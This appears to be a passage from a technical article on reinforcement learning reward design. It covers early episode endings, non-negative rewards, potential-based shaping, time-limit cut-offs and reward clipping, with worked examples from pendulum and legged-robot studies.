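They then ended each episode when the tilt passed 2.0 radians (about 115 degrees). This removed that dip, because the pendulum could no longer reach the hanging position, but a new dip appeared at θ = 0.5. With a positive θ, the controller pushes the pendulum in the direction it is already leaning and quickly knocks it over, which ends the episode and stops the costs.

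The equations of motion roughly explain why the new dip is at 0.5. A harder push shortens the fall, but the force itself costs more. If the pendulum starts at rest and one treats gravity as proportional to the tilt, the total cost of a fall is proportional to

(1 + θ²)/√(θ + 0.098).

The penalty is 3.19 at θ = 0, 1.62 at 0.5 and 1.91 at 1. It is lowest at about 0.52, so the policy there falls over with the smallest penalty. Balancing has a smaller penalty still, but a learner that starts near 0.52 would have to go through policies with larger penalties to find it.

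Their first remedy is to add a penalty to the step that ends the episode, or a living bonus to all the others. The plot with a bonus no longer has the false optimum. The second remedy is to turn the costs into rewards. Instead of paying the squared tilt and the squared force, the controller earns

e^(-tilt²) + e^(-force²).

Each part of the reward lies between 0 and 1, so no step can have a negative reward, and the agent can no longer avoid further losses by falling over. The designer also doesn't have to choose the size of a penalty or bonus.

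This reward still needs the early ending. A pendulum hanging straight down with no force applied gets almost nothing for its angle but 1 for its lack of effort, which is half the maximum reward of 2, and it could get that on every step if the episode continued. Ending the episode at 2.0 radians prevents this, so Hämäläinen and colleagues suggest using early endings and non-negative rewards together by default.

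The drawback is slower learning, because a learner far from upright gets little guidance from the reward. Bringing the tilt down from 3 radians to 2 lowers the squared cost by 5 but raises the reward by only 0.018. In tests where a program optimised the whole sequence of forces directly, the reward version made slower progress over ten runs. In plots of that harder problem, as in the single curve, early endings added local optima when the controller was trained on costs and smoothed the landscape when it was trained on rewards. The plots are weaker evidence than the complete curve for θ because they show only random slices of a problem with many variables.

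### Rewarding progress without changing the best policy

A designer may also reward an agent for getting closer to its goal, so that it doesn't give up before finding it. This is called reward shaping, and it can easily lead the agent into a loop. Klassen's course slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016), describe a 1998 experiment in which Randløv and Alstrøm taught an agent to ride a bicycle. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but didn't punish it for riding away, and it rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

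Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced such bugs to a missing balance between gains and losses. Their solution is to give every state s a number P(s), its potential, and to add

F = g P(s') - P(s)

to the reward for moving from s to s'. In Klassen's simplified bicycle task there is no discounting, each step costs 1 and each step towards the goal earns an extra 3. One step forwards and one step back then earn 2 - 1 = 1, so the agent can profit forever. If the extra 3 comes from a potential that rises by 3 per step, the step back loses the same 3. The round trip costs 2, just as it did before the shaping.

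Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, adds up the shaping rewards over an episode of N steps. The potential of every state in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and only the two ends remain:

shaped return = original return + g^N P(last state) - P(first state).

The agent can't affect the potential of the first state. If the potential of the last state is zero, every policy's return from a given starting state shifts by the same amount, so the best policy stays the best.

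The guarantee also means that shaping can't fix a reward whose best policy is bad. At g = 0.9, the agent on the strip still leaps into the pit, whatever potential the designer chooses. Shaping can help at g = 0.99, where going to the door is better but an agent early in training may not discover that. The ideal potential would be the true value of each state, because the reward would then show immediately whether a move was good, but in practice the designer has to guess those values.

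The same formula explains how rewarding a good posture differs from rewarding an improvement in posture. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* describes this difference for a walking robot. A direct reward gives the robot the potential itself at every step, whereas a potential-based reward gives it the improvement in potential. If an upright posture has a potential of 1, a robot that just stands there receives 1 per step from the direct reward. With the potential-based reward and g = 0.99, it loses 0.01 per step.

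### The potential of the last state

Grześ shows that shaping can make an agent prefer the worse ending if the last state keeps a potential of its own. In the example, an agent in a state with a potential of 0 can move to ending A, which gives no reward and has a potential of 1,000, or to ending B, which gives a reward of 100 and has a potential of 10. Without shaping, B is better. With shaping, the agent receives 1,000g for A and 100 + 10g for B, where g is the discount factor, so it prefers A whenever g is above 10/99, or about 0.10.

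The problem arises because the program stops at the end of the episode, so the agent receives the gain from shaping but not the losses that would follow. If the agent stayed in ending A as an absorbing state and the shaping continued, it would lose (1 - g) × 1,000 on every further step. Those losses would add up to 1,000 and cancel the gain exactly. Setting the potential to zero at the end removes both the gain and the later losses.

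Simply leaving out the shaping reward on the last move doesn't work, although Grześ had proposed this himself in earlier work. Suppose each ending now lies two moves away, and the square before A has a potential of 1,000 while the square before B has 10. At g = 0.9, the totals are:

| Route | No shaping | No shaping reward on the last move | Zero potential at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| To A, reward 0 | 0 | 900 | 0 |
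| To B, reward 100 | 90 | 99 | 90 |

If the potential is zero at the end, the last move into A includes a shaping reward of -1,000, which cancels what the agent gained on the way.

A last move like this can mislead an agent early in training, even though the totals for whole episodes are right. Suppose the potential on the strip is twice the number of the square, and zero at the pit and the door. At g = 0.99, the first step to the right then has a reward of 0.96 instead of -1, which helps, but the move through the door has a reward of 15 - 22 = -7. A potential of minus twice the distance to the door avoids this, since the last move then has a reward of 17. With this potential, though, the leap into the pit from square 1 has an immediate reward of 22. Going to the door is still worth 4 points more in total, but the agent has to learn about the whole route before its estimates reflect that.

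A living bonus of b per step can also be treated as potential-based shaping. With discount factor g, a constant potential of -b/(1 - g) adds exactly b to every ordinary step, and setting the potential to zero at the end adds b/(1 - g) to the last step. A living bonus is therefore harmless if every ending gives the agent the discounted total of the bonuses it could have collected by going on forever. The fix that gives imitation learners a reward in the absorbing state follows the same principle.

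### Cut-offs that are not endings

All these calculations assume that the program distinguishes real endings from cutoffs such as time limits. Treating a time limit as a real ending can undo the effect of a living bonus.

With a discount factor of g = 0.99, a robot that earns 1 for every step it stands and never falls can expect a total discounted reward of 100. If episodes last 50 steps and the robot can't observe the time, each step seems to carry a 1 in 50 chance of ending all future reward. The algorithm then estimates the total at about 34. This underestimates the loss from a fall by two thirds, so the living bonus deters falling much less than the designer intended.

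Pardo and colleagues correct this by treating a cut-off like any other step in the learning update, so the target still includes the estimated value of the state the agent had reached. They tested this on the one-legged Hopper, with training episodes of 200 steps (according to their introduction) or 300 (according to their description of the experiment). The agent learned to hop for at least a million steps, or two hours, and did much better than the standard version.

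The correction also helped an agent that learns from a store of past experience, in a gridworld with a penalty of 1 per step and a limit of 200 steps. Where cut-offs occur depends on how the agent behaves at the time, so old records of them become misleading as it improves. With the standard method, a larger store made learning much slower, but with the correction learning was fast and the size of the store hardly mattered. The correction needs reasonable estimates for the states at the cut-off. These may be poor if the agent has rarely explored beyond those states, so Pardo and colleagues recommend varying the starting positions.

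Shaping also requires care when an episode is cut off. Grześ's rule sets the potential to zero wherever an episode stops, including at a time limit. This is correct if the program counts no reward after the cut-off. If the program adds an estimate of later reward, it should leave the potential unchanged. That estimate comes from shaped rewards, so it is already lower by the potential of the last state, and setting the potential to zero would subtract it a second time.

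### Episodes of fixed length

A designer can prevent the agent from ending an episode early by making every episode run for the same number of steps. A robot that falls then stays on the ground and keeps losing reward until the episode ends. Adding a constant to every reward doesn't affect which behaviour scores best, because it changes every episode's total by the same amount. The designer therefore doesn't have to balance a bonus against a penalty.

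*DeepMimic* (2018), which trains simulated characters to imitate recorded movements, ends an episode when the character falls. Without this rule, most of the early data would show characters struggling on the ground, and the network would use much of its capacity on situations that don't matter. The character also gets zero reward for the rest of the episode, which discourages falling as long as the rewards it would have earned are positive.

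The agent can still exploit the known end of a fixed episode. When Pardo and colleagues let the Hopper observe the remaining time, it learned to throw itself forwards just before the end to gain distance, because falling then would not reduce its reward. This "photo finish", as they call it, is a good strategy in a race that ends there, but useless for a robot that should keep moving.

*Advanced Skills by Learning Locomotion and Local Navigation End-to-End* (2022) trains a legged robot to reach a target within a time limit, with the main reward only at the end of the episode. If that reward doesn't last long enough, the robot learns to jump or lean towards the target at the last moment, which would make a physical robot crash. The reward therefore covers a period before the end, and the robot has to arrive and stay there to collect all of it.

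Discounting causes another problem in this task by encouraging the robot to delay walking. The robot receives penalties throughout the episode, and they are larger when it walks. Suppose the episode lasts 300 steps and the walk takes 50, with a penalty of 1 for each step of walking. At g = 0.99, the discounted penalties total 39.5 if the robot sets off immediately, but only 3.2 if it first waits for 250 steps. The final reward is the same in both cases, so the robot does best to wait. The designers added a separate penalty for stalling.

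### Clipping negative rewards in walking robots

Simulated walking robots often combine features that the pendulum study warns about. In *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), the reward is a weighted sum of nine terms. The robot earns reward for following the commanded speed and is penalised for using force, moving jerkily or bumping its legs. The episode ends if its body touches the ground. Early in training, a robot that moves badly could easily have a negative total on most steps, in which case falling early would limit its losses.

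One simple safeguard is to replace any negative total reward with zero. The *legged robot config* documentation for LeggedGym-Ex, a framework for training legged robots, lists a setting called "only_positive_rewards" that is on by default. The documentation describes it only as "Whether to only use positive rewards" and gives no reason for it. The setting is probably meant to prevent early falls, since a robot whose rewards can't go below zero has no negative rewards to avoid by falling.

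If the setting raises each negative step total to 0, as its name suggests, it removes the incentive to fall without adding one to stay up. When every step's total would be negative, the robot earns 0 whether it falls or not. It also gets no credit for improving a total from -3 to -1, because its reward increases only once the total rises above 0. Clipping would also remove a penalty for falling if the program added the penalty first.

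Clipping can also change which way of walking is best. Compare a steady gait with one that lurches forwards on one step and pays heavily for it on the next:

| Gait | First step | Second step | Total | Total after clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Lurching | 1 | -3 | -2 | 1 |

With clipping, the robot gains by concentrating its penalties in a few very bad steps, because anything below zero costs the same.

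*CaT* (2024), short for "Constraints as Terminations", keeps most of the penalties out of the total, because rewards with a dozen terms take a lot of work to tune and still don't guarantee that the robot respects its limits. When the robot breaks a limit, the method cuts its future reward in proportion to the violation but lets the simulation continue. A 30 per cent cut lowers an expected future reward of 50 points to 35 but raises one of -50 to -35, so this method too depends on keeping the expected future reward positive.
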